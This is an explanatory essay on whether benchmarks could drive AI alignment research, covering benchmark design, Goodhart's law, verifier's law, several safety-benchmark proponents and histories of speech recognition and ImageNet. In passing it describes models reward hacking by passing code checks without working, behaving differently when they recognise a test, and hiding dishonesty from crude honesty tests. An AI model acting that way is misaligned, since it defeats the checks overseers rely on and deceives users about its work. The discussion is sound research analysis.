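# The argument that benchmarks drive progress, applied to AI safety

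## What a benchmark is and what alignment research tries to achieve

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Some researchers think benchmarks drove much of the progress in areas such as recognising objects in photographs and answering questions about a text. They argue that good benchmarks could do the same for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend. Whether they are right depends on how benchmarks work and on how closely what alignment researchers care about resembles what benchmarks already measure.

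### The parts of a benchmark

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a benchmark has four components: a learning problem, which specifies what the system must predict; a standard dataset, which its makers split into a training set and a test set; a metric; and a public leaderboard, which ranks systems by their scores. The paper's example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The system must identify the digit in each image, and the metric is the share of test images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

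An invented case shows the parts at work. Suppose a group wants a filter for junk mail. The learning problem is to decide, from the text of an email, whether it is junk. The group labels 1,000 emails by hand, publishes 800 of them with their labels as the training set, and releases the other 200 without labels as the test set. The metric is accuracy on those 200. Three teams send in their answers:

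| Rank | System | Correct on the 800 training emails | Correct on the 200 test emails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statistical model that learns from word counts | 760 | 184 | 92% |
| 2 | Hand-written list of suspicious phrases | 696 | 172 | 86% |
| 3 | Program that memorises the training emails and guesses on the rest | 800 | 104 | 52% |

The third program is perfect on the emails it was trained on and nearly useless on new ones, so only the test column should be used to judge the programs.

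In symbols, let $f$ be the system, $x_i$ the $i$-th test email, $y_i$ its true label and $N$ the number of test emails. The function $\ell$ is 0 when the system's answer matches the label and 1 when it does not. The error on the test set is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

which for the winning filter is 16/200, or 0.08. What the group really wants to know is the expected error, the average over all the emails of this sort that the filter might ever meet. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the test error stand in for it: the test data are independent of the system, the examples are independent draws from one unchanging population, and there are enough of them. With 200 emails the standard error on a score of 92% is about two percentage points, so a rival at 91% would not be reliably worse.

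Even when all three conditions hold, the result applies only to emails like those in the test. To show that the filter spots junk mail well in general, someone has to show that it would score similarly on other collections of email, and that the test captures what people mean by junk. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat these as separate inferences that need separate evidence.

Hardt and Recht's machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) dates the use of datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s. Late in that decade DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted what is now called the common task framework, in which competing groups work on one defined problem with shared data and a shared metric, and a neutral party scores the results.

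Two benchmarks recur in the argument about alignment. One is the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010, in which a system must name the object in a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 images for validation (checking a system during development) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. The metric is top-5 error, which counts an image as a mistake only if none of the system's five guesses matches its label. The organisers chose this rule because each photograph carries a single label, and one labelled "strawberry" may well contain an apple too. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the rule also gives full marks to a system that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature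 schnauzer.

The other is SuperGLUE, a test of how well systems understand written English. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues introduced it in *SuperGLUE* (2019), after systems had overtaken non-expert humans on its predecessor, GLUE, in little more than a year. It has eight tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions about a short passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The overall score is the unweighted average of the eight, because the designers found no fair way to weight them differently. They keep the test labels private and limit each user to two submissions a day and six a month, which makes it hard to fit a system to the test by trial and error. At publication, they estimated human performance at 89.8, while BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 69.0.

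SuperGLUE and GLUE also show how quickly people come to treat a score as a measure of more than the tasks tested. GLUE is a set of nine tasks, yet according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), it came to be treated as a marker of progress for the whole field of language processing.

### Training towards an objective, and ranking by a score

Training a machine-learning system means changing its adjustable numbers to reduce some measure of error, called the training objective. Hardt and Recht describe an early and very simple case, the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It multiplied each pixel of a 20-by-20 image by a coefficient, added up the results and sorted the image into one of two classes according to whether the sum was positive. Whenever it chose the wrong class, it adjusted the coefficients slightly. Modern language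 models are vastly larger, but their training follows the same principle. They are first trained to predict the next word of a text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction.

Ranking a system on a leaderboard does not change its parameters. The metric can differ from the quantity that training minimized, and Freiesleben and Zezulka add that developers need not have trained the system on the benchmark's problem. For example, a language model trained only to predict words can be tested on arithmetic.

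A benchmark affects which models developers keep, even when it isn't part of the training objective. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), an article about language models and theories of how humans learn language, compares the effect of ranking to evolution. Developers produce many variants of a model, keep the ones that score well and discard the rest. Some of this selection happens publicly on leaderboards, and some happens before release, when developers adjust a model until it passes the tests they expect others to run.

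A benchmark can influence AI development to different degrees. Developers may include it in the training objective, use it to choose between finished models, or do neither. The degree matters because, under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

Outsiders usually cannot tell how much a developer has optimized for a benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts a benchmark as "optimized for" if at least one leading AI laboratory has reported a result on it. By this rough rule, MMLU, a large set of exam questions, is a target and GeoBench is not. Estimates of model capability were slightly higher on the targeted benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that ordinary selection does little damage, because a laboratory can report a test it never tuned for and can tune for a test it never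 reports.

### Hill-climbing and diagnosis

People use benchmarks for two different purposes. In hill-climbing, a researcher changes a method, reruns the benchmark, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats. ImageNet and the eight main tasks of SuperGLUE are hill-climbing benchmarks, and their leaderboards are meant to encourage this process. A diagnostic benchmark tests whether a system has some property or has crossed some threshold. For example, a developer who tests whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen wants an accurate answer and does not want the score to rise.

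Wang and colleagues included a diagnostic set for gender bias, called Winogender, in SuperGLUE alongside the eight ranked tasks. Its sentences come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and the "gender parity score" is the share of pairs on which a system gives the same answer both times. They warned that a poor score is clear evidence of bias, but a good score does not show that a system is free of it, since the bias may appear in situations the set does not cover. A program that always gives the same answer gets perfect parity without understanding anything. BERT came close to this, with a parity of 97.8% but only 51.7% of questions answered correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

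Like Winogender, many alignment tests can reveal a fault but cannot show that there is none. If researchers then optimize their methods for such a test, a good score becomes even harder to interpret, because a method may have learned to avoid faults only in the cases the test contains.

Current alignment research tries to manage this by using different benchmarks for different purposes. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes work by the AI developer Anthropic in which AI agents devise methods for correcting faults in other models. Each fault has a suite of three kinds of benchmarks. The agents try to raise the score on the hill-climbing benchmarks. Held-out benchmarks, which the agents do not optimize for, test whether the improvement generalizes. Capability benchmarks track general ability, to catch methods that make a model safer by making it less capable overall.

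### The bitter lesson

Part of the appeal of a measurable target comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good outcomes). Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first but later stops helping, and somebody then overtakes them with a simpler method and far more computing power.

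His examples come from several areas of AI. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

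Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search needs a way to compare options, and learning needs an error to reduce. Sutton does not discuss benchmarks, but one can infer from his essay that if progress comes mostly from computation, the most useful thing a researcher can supply is an objective for it. Anyone with more computing power can use it on a problem that has a trusted, easily obtained score, but without such a score the extra computation has nothing to optimize.

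Sutton's examples have clear criteria of success. Chess and Go have a winner, and anyone can check a transcript against what the speaker said. His history is therefore good evidence of what computation achieves once such a criterion exists, but much weaker evidence that people can devise one for whatever problem they choose.

### Capability and alignment

Capability is what a system can do, such as reason, write code or recall facts. Alignment is how far it pursues what its developers and users intend. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, models sometimes write code that passes the automatic checks without doing the job, even though they understand that the user wanted a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and better programming skill alone does not prevent it.

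Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and put the contrast in terms of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 knows more than GPT-2 and writes more coherently, so on any capability benchmark it is better. On a safety benchmark it may come out worse, because it could help to design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Context matters too, since the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it useful to a poisoner. (Safety in this sense is broader than alignment, as it includes harm done by a model that faithfully obeys a malicious user.)

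The two kinds of test also differ in what a good result shows. *Stated Values, Revealed Habits*, a forum post on measuring how AI systems behave, observes that knowing a mathematics problem is a test does not help anyone solve it, but knowing that an ethical dilemma is a test may change the response completely. A correct proof therefore shows that a model can produce one, while a decent choice in a staged dilemma shows only how the model behaves in that staged situation.

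*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a post by an alignment researcher, compares alignment auditing with fields that have settled on what to measure. Designers of model architectures try to reduce perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and efficiency engineers try to raise throughput. These measures are imperfect, but researchers trust them enough to treat improving them as the job.

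The post then presents an imagined conversation in which an alignment researcher, Alice, tries to explain her goal to an outsider. He suggests that she wants to stop people from tricking models into breaking their rules, and she replies that this is related but not quite it. He suggests making models helpful and harmless, and she concedes that existing training mostly does that, though not always. He then suggests that she finds and fixes faults such as reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Alice replies that she regards those faults as test cases for a general solution, so a cure for reward hacking that left sycophancy untouched might or might not count as progress, depending on how it worked. She wants a property that should hold in situations nobody has thought of yet, which a fixed list of test questions is poorly suited to testing for. Of the benchmarks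 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for kinds of failure that their designers specified in advance.

One practical response is to give up on a single score. *Automated Alignment Researchers* works with ten separate failures, among them deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). That makes each one measurable, but anyone comparing how well aligned two models are overall still has to weight the ten against each other. SuperGLUE could average its tasks equally because the weighting mattered little, but in safety it matters a good deal. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, by multiplying the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content.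 Sexual requests were also over a hundred times more common, so by their formula the model would let through roughly one self-harm request in every 90,000 queries and one sexual request in every 110. (Their table prints a lower figure for sexual content than their own inputs give.) The formula doesn't account for how bad each outcome is. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

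Some alignment research is also hard to score because it is more conceptual. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on handing the work over to AI systems, distinguishes this research from empirical alignment research, which looks like ordinary experimental science. It rates even the empirical kind as harder to evaluate than tasks where the aim is to make a number go up.

Researchers also disagree about whether a score would be desirable. One reader of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* called the title an oxymoron, arguing that great science produces new concepts that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. On this view, machine learning's devotion to scores partly explains why people understand AI systems so poorly, and alignment research would be wrong to copy it. The reply was that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a very good way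 to show that an insight is real, as physicists did in 1945 with the atomic bomb. The objector answered that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve.

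## How proponents state the argument, and the premises it needs

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside wrote a series of forum posts urging AI safety researchers to work more like the rest of machine learning. Hendrycks had already made several benchmarks, including MMLU. He now directs the Center for AI Safety, where Woodside was the first employee. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that machine learning researchers had made breakthroughs in protein folding and poker despite relying on a publishing system they considered badly flawed, and that safety researchers should copy whatever makes the field so effective.

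### Metrics, theory and datasets

Hendrycks and Woodside believe the field is effective because it defines goals and measures progress towards them. To find a metric for a problem, someone has to simplify the problem. Once the metric exists, everyone can see whether a method did well and compare methods that have nothing else in common. A good metric also reveals small improvements, so researchers can build on each one.

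Proponents call the simplified problem a microcosm. A team designing a racing bicycle might begin in a wind tunnel, which is much simpler than a road race but similar enough to teach them something. In the proponents' account, ImageNet played the same role in computer vision. Few researchers cared about sorting photographs of cats, but methods that did well on ImageNet also did well at tasks such as tracing the outlines of objects, and some of them carried over to speech and text. Proponents say other microcosms leave out too much, such as some gridworlds, which are toy environments where an agent moves from square to square.

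Hendrycks and Woodside are much less hopeful about theory. From the 1980s, many able people treated computer vision as applied mathematics and did not solve it. Neural networks trained on large collections of images later made far more headway. Researchers struggle to explain why some standard techniques work even in hindsight, so Hendrycks and Woodside doubt that anyone can predict from theory alone which ones will. Progress comes from trying many things, which requires knowing which attempts helped.

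Their last reason for investing in benchmarks is that datasets outlast methods. Every so often a new technique makes most earlier methods obsolete, as BERT did in language processing. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a method that was still useful in 2022, but could have built a dataset that was, or trained people who went on to work on safety.

This is fairly thin evidence that metrics caused the progress. The history of computer vision shows that theory did badly, but it doesn't separate the effect of having a metric from the effects of more data and more computing power, both of which Hendrycks and Woodside credit for the advances of the 2010s. Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it, matters for safety and had a metric that researchers tracked for years, yet in their own review of trends they describe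 progress on it as fairly slow. They also warn that mathematically gifted researchers tend to overrate theory because they are good at it, and the same caution applies to a successful benchmark maker who recommends making benchmarks.

One reader objected that the history was irrelevant to safety, unless the plan was to reduce AI safety to "just find good metrics for safe behaviour". The reader added that people need theory to understand systems well enough to notice risks that the benchmarks miss. Woodside replied that theory's poor record in deep learning was a reason to expect little from it in safety too. He granted that if iterative engineering could never make AI safe, its success with capabilities would not matter and people should work on theory however poor the odds, but he didn't accept that premise.

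The reader answered that theory had lost a contest over performance, not safety. A safe method may well perform worse, since a system that ignores privacy law, for example, has more data to learn from. Theorists had also predicted some failures of machine learning systems before anyone observed them. Woodside's concession seems to me the important part of the exchange because it makes the argument from history conditional. The history can show that measuring and iterating works well for a certain kind of problem, but someone still has to show that alignment is that kind of problem.

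### What the design rules are for

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks wrote with Woodside's help, turns the argument into advice for people who build benchmarks. It gives a practical reason for each of its main rules on scoring.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Include at least a few thousand test examples | Researchers can detect a gain of 1% and build on it |
| Use a metric the field already knows | Few people can say what "a cross entropy loss of 1.8" means |
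| Set a clear floor and ceiling, and report random and human scores | Without a ceiling, researchers fear that systems have already reached it |
| Report one overall number | People remember and report one number more readily than eight |
| Start with low scores | If systems already score 90%, researchers assume that little is left to do |
| Do without human graders | Human grading is expensive, and academics need ethics approval for it |
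| Avoid updating the benchmark | Scores from different years stay comparable |

The first rule follows from sampling error. The invented junk-mail filter in the previous section scored 92% on 200 emails, with a standard error of about two percentage points. On 5,000 emails the standard error would be about 0.4 points, and a one-point improvement would begin to be distinguishable from chance.

Most of the other rules are meant to get people to use the benchmark. Hendrycks thinks that the qualities of a benchmark multiply rather than add, so one serious defect, such as awkward software or a high cost per run, can leave an otherwise excellent benchmark with no influence. Researchers also prefer tests that other researchers report, so popular benchmarks become more popular. He therefore advises designers to write clean code, to avoid tasks that need expertise in several fields at once, and to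 publish a simple baseline and a method that beats it, to show that progress is possible.

The features that make a benchmark popular can keep it from measuring the right thing. Hendrycks says that leaving out an overall average is a very bad idea, even when the subcategories differ in kind. In a safety benchmark, that average hides how much weight each kind of failure receives, and most readers will see only the average. Low starting scores can also distort comparisons between models. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, includes some questions chosen because the language model GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts later models built on GPT-3 at an unfair disadvantage.

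The rule against human graders matters most for alignment. Hendrycks's deeper reason for it is that a designer who needs people to judge each answer has not yet worked out what good performance is. That may be true of research on honesty or good judgement, but it doesn't tell researchers how to define good performance. He says that turning a vague idea into a metric is the hardest part of designing a benchmark, much harder than collecting data. One of his suggestions is to write down the phrases researchers use to explain a fuzzy concept, then ask how many of them a proposed benchmark would cover.

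Hendrycks also expects people to game benchmarks, and his main defence is to make them varied. A program that generates arithmetic problems by changing the numbers adds only one kind of variation, while word problems written by different people vary in many ways at once. ImageNet's many categories made it harder to game, although nobody understood this until about a decade later. He accepts that researchers may eventually solve a benchmark without solving the problem behind it, and that somebody then has to build a new one that exposes what the old one missed.

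### Why good safety benchmarks might be scarce

Duan (2022), in *Race to the Top*, gave the argument a political side. She thinks benchmarks would show which lines of safety research are working and give researchers a career reason to pursue them. She particularly had researchers in China in mind, since a leaderboard is a fairly apolitical way to reach them. Benchmarks would also give auditors and regulators something to measure, though she calls benchmarks essential but insufficient for auditing.

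She hoped that laboratories would compete on safety if the public could see the results. Her precedent is a contest run by an association of Finnish construction employers, in which inspectors visited building sites and scored their safety. More than 70% of sites took part, and the researchers who evaluated the contest estimated that it prevented 4,000 accidents and three deaths a year. The example is encouraging, but the inspectors saw the actual workplace and came unannounced, whereas a developer who runs a published benchmark knows exactly what is on it.

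Duan didn't expect good safety benchmarks to appear on their own. She estimated that a typical one costs around $30,000 and takes two or three people less than a year, so money is a minor obstacle. Skill is scarcer, because a designer has to think clearly about a messy concept (such as what it would mean for a model to believe something), know the technical field well, and foresee which abilities people will develop by chasing the score. The designer also needs access to advanced models and a good enough reputation that rival laboratories will accept the benchmark.

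Incentives make the shortage worse. Junior researchers do better by competing on established benchmarks than by taking a risk on a new one. A company that cares only about prestige and revenue would rather have a weak safety benchmark, or none, since a good one would oblige it to spend more on safety. Governments may want good benchmarks but lack the expertise to make them. As one remedy, the Center for AI Safety was offering up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas at the time.

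Duan found that safety benchmarks were rare in 2022, but by January 2026 Yu and colleagues had 210 to review. Duan's worry about quality has held up better. Yu and colleagues found technical flaws, weak links between what the benchmarks measure and real-world outcomes, and too little use of established risk-management methods.

Some of the organisations Duan hoped would cooperate have done so. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced a benchmark of risk and reliability from MLCommons, an industry consortium, with contributors from Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and the European Commission's AI Office. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on it, partly to fix flaws that the makers of the 2024 version had found in it, which could give people a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) classes the new benchmark as a test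 of product safety. A test of finished products fits Duan's case for audits well, but it is much further from the idea that researchers could solve alignment by raising a score.

### From measuring to optimizing

The clearest source of that idea is work on capabilities. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, and a layperson can quickly tell whether a website works, although engineers may have needed years to build it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Verifying every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but learning whether it is good for most people would take years.

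From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law. The easier it is to verify a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
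4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as well as sort right from wrong.

Wei explains that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step gives a clear signal. Hendrycks and Woodside describe people who use scores to choose what to try next. In Wei's version, the system trains directly on the score, which makes optimization faster and makes the system much more likely to exploit any flaw in the check.

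He supports the law with the record of the past ten years. Virtually all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, and AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks that people have proposed. He remarks that a benchmark that failed those conditions would have difficulty becoming popular. That weakens his evidence, because it means the record contains very few tasks that are hard to verify. The record shows that AI is good at what people can check, but it doesn't show how much of what people care about can be checked.

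People can sometimes make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and thorough test cases do the same for a programming exercise. Wei doesn't discuss alignment, but his law would predict rapid progress on honesty if someone could write the equivalent of an answer key for it.

In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, researchers associated with Anthropic, applied much the same reasoning to alignment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They studied how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. They call the problem "outcome-gradable" because anyone who has the correct answers can score how much of the strong model's potential a method recovers. Their AI agents scored far higher than the methods two of the researchers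 had tuned by hand.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to "designing evals", meaning finding metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. Human researchers would then spend less time on well-defined problems and more on vague ones. They acknowledge that most current alignment research is not outcome-gradable, and hope to overcome this in stages. A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people use whatever imperfect guidance they have to train strong models on problems that nobody can grade reliably.

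### The five premises

Taken together, these texts contain an argument that benchmarks could do for alignment what they did for capabilities. It needs five premises:

1. **Historical premise:** benchmarks caused much of the progress in capabilities.
2. **Mechanism premise:** they did so by giving researchers and compute (the computation used to train or run a system) a clear target to optimize.
3. **Measurability premise:** people can turn the alignment properties that matter into such targets.
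4. **Transfer premise:** gains on those targets carry over to behaviour outside the test.
5. **Separability premise:** safety benchmarks reward something more than general capability.

No proponent defends all five, and they mean different things by some of them.

| Premise | Hendrycks and Woodside | Duan | Wei | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Assert it | Assumes that benchmarks steer research | Asserts it for verifiable tasks | Do not rely on it |
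| Mechanism | Researchers iterate on a shared score | Laboratories compete for prestige | Training on a reliable check | AI agents iterate on a score |
| Measurability | True of many safety problems | Possible but difficult | True only where checking is easy | True of outcome-gradable problems |
| Transfer | Partial, so the field needs new benchmarks | Expects benchmarks to decay | Not discussed for alignment | Uncertain, so test on new datasets |
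| Separability | A condition that research should meet | A risk to manage | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Hendrycks had been more guarded about measurability a year before the forum posts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) called for new benchmarks of how systems cope with rare and extreme events. It also said that happiness, good judgement and human autonomy are hard to define and measure, and that systems will optimize what people can measure. Companies can count clicks and viewing time, for example, but maximizing either can harm viewers' wellbeing. The paper treated this as a reason to work harder on measurement. Together, the paper and the 2022 posts hold that many safety problems can be measured now, but that some of the most important human values cannot yet be.

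Duan goes further in one respect, arguing that to solve a problem, researchers must say what it consists of and what would count as progress, and that doing so already amounts to designing a benchmark. This is persuasive up to a point, but it stretches the word "benchmark" to cover any clear statement of a goal. Researchers can know what would count as progress and still lack an easily computed, automatic score that a thousand agents could optimize.

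The transfer premise divides the proponents more sharply. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a mathematical or engineering problem, checks them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Overfitting is harmless there, because people only want the solution to that one problem. But it matters in alignment research, because researchers who test a model's honesty on a few thousand questions care about its honesty on all the others.

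Duan acknowledged that a crude test of honesty penalises only obvious lies, so it favours both honest models and those that hide their dishonesty well. She still thought a bad benchmark was better than none, because critics can find fault with a published test more easily than with vague claims about "best practices". She also suggested that designers should almost never put the word "safety" in a benchmark's name, and should say exactly which property they measure.

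Hendrycks and Woodside accept that metrics tend to break down when people optimize hard for them, but they deny that every objective must therefore fail. Companies pursue profit, yet laws stop most of them from having their competitors murdered. In the same way, they suggest, other systems could monitor an AI that is optimizing an imperfect objective. The analogy gives some support to the transfer premise, but it also implies that the metric is not enough on its own. They acknowledge that this approach would fail against a system far more intelligent than the ones monitoring it.

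The separability premise responds to a worry that safety research may speed up AI in general. A system with a more accurate picture of the world is less likely to cause accidents, but it is also more powerful. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers who claim a safety improvement to show with measurements that they had not only raised general capability. Duan raised the same concern about truthfulness benchmarks, which can reward a model for knowing more facts. Neither source shows that most safety benchmarks separate safety from general capability.

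### A modest version and a strong version

The premises support two different conclusions. The modest one is that a good benchmark attracts researchers to a neglected safety problem and lets them see which methods work. It needs little from the historical premise beyond the claim that benchmarks direct attention. It can still hold if benchmark gains transfer imperfectly, as long as people check those gains elsewhere and replace tests that are no longer useful. Duan's essay and most of what Hendrycks and Woodside wrote support this conclusion.

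The strong version of the argument is that a good metric and enough compute will solve alignment problems. It needs all five premises, and the transfer premise has to hold under far more optimization than academic researchers ever applied to ImageNet. If the metric misses part of what people care about, optimizing with more compute will exploit the gap sooner.

Hendrycks and Woodside considered a similar possibility, that under the bitter lesson, reducing the risk from AI might depend mainly on how much compute, data and engineering effort people devote to safety. They thought this unlikely and expected ideas to keep mattering, particularly on new problems. Their example was applying transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, to images. Researchers spent more than a year trying to reduce the computation one approach needed. Then a team at Google had the idea of cutting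 each image into patches, which made the method practical and improved its results.

Wei holds the strong version for tasks that are easy to verify, but does not say whether alignment is one of them. Wen and colleagues come closest to holding it for alignment. They limit the claim to problems with gradable outcomes, but they also hope that solving one such problem will make it possible to solve the rest. Their evidence so far comes from small models, and when they tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also raise the possibility that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models where they were found.

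## Four fields in which a shared test was followed by rapid progress

People who argue that benchmarks caused much of the progress in AI capabilities usually cite speech recognition, image recognition, language understanding and protein structure prediction. In each field, researchers agreed on a shared test, and scores later rose quickly. But data and computing power grew at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the test itself.

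### Speech recognition and the common task framework

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a letter to an acoustics journal attacking research on speech recognition. He thought researchers built machines on a hunch, spent a great deal of money and learned nothing certain. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. Pierce had also chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to cut its funding for machine translation, so his opinion carried weight. Bell Labs dropped speech recognition for several years.

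In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell advised speech recognition researchers to use many more kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to grammar and meaning, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). DARPA then paid several teams to try this. The program had a numerical goal, but each team tested its system on its own topic, such as travel budgets or facts about ships, which made it hard to tell which approach was better. DARPA ended the program in 1976.

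When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, its program manager, Charles Wayne, organised the work in a way that met Pierce's objection. Every team received the same recordings, and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) scored the results as a neutral party. *Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers* (Pallett, 1985) had already described the factors that affect a recognizer's score and the procedures for testing recognizers. The first tests took place in March 1987.

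The metric was word error rate. If a system's transcript has $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ extra words, and the correct transcript has $N$ words, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose a speaker says "the ship sails at noon" and the system writes "the ship sales noon now". The transcript has one wrong word, one missing word and one extra word. That makes three errors for five spoken words, so the error rate is 60%.

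*State of the art in continuous speech recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1995) reported that the error rate had fallen by more than a factor of five in a decade. Whenever systems did well on a task, program managers moved on to a harder one, from short queries to newspaper text read aloud, then to radio and television news, and then to telephone conversations. The lowest error rate on broadcast news was 27% in a 1995 pilot. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported lowest rates of 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. The pilot used a single radio program, so its figure is only roughly comparable with the other two.

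The evaluations supplied the data and a way to compare systems, and they also changed the pace of research. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites Kenneth Church, a veteran of the field, for the view that the main benefit was hill-climbing. Researchers no longer had to wait for an occasional evaluation to find out whether an idea had worked. Huang and his co-authors agree that the shared recordings were critical.

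Even so, Huang and colleagues give most of the credit to statistical machine learning, backed by more computing power and far more data. The central technique was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the observed result of a sequence of hidden states and learns the probabilities of moving between them. Dragon, one of the first systems to use it, dates from DARPA's program of the 1970s, a decade before the first shared test. The technique therefore came before the evaluations, which probably settled the argument about it. Linguists knew that human language is not a Markov process, and many AI researchers doubted that so simple a model could represent grammar and meaning. Those objections were harder to press against a system that made fewer mistakes than its rivals on the same recordings.

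The scores also left out speed, which users cared about. The best broadcast-news system in 1998 took about 2,000 times the length of a recording to transcribe it. The organisers therefore ran a separate test for systems that finished within ten times the length of the recording, and the best of those had an error rate of 16.1%. Dragon Systems, which sold dictation software, put speed first from the start. Baker, who led the company, and his co-authors attribute its success to simplified algorithms that ran in real time on an ordinary desktop computer, rather than to a lower error rate.

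After 2010 neural networks replaced part of the older statistical methods, and error rates on telephone speech fell sharply again. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* reported that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on one standard set of conversations, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM reached 5.5% in 2017, but its researchers measured human error at 5.1% and concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that machines had not caught up. The two estimates of human error differ by more than the two systems do. Most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training data, which makes it easier for machines than a test with new speakers would be. An IBM manager quoted in Speech Technology's *IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate* credited the company's gains to deep learning (training neural networks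 with many layers) and faster graphics processors (GPUs).

### ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017. The table gives the winning top-5 error on the classification task.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features |
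| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% | Deep neural network |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | Combination of deep networks |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | Deep neural network |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, those for 2015 and 2017 from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the 2016 figure from the contest's published results. Human error on the task is usually estimated at about 5%, but that estimate is based mostly on the results of one researcher who practised on the images first. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

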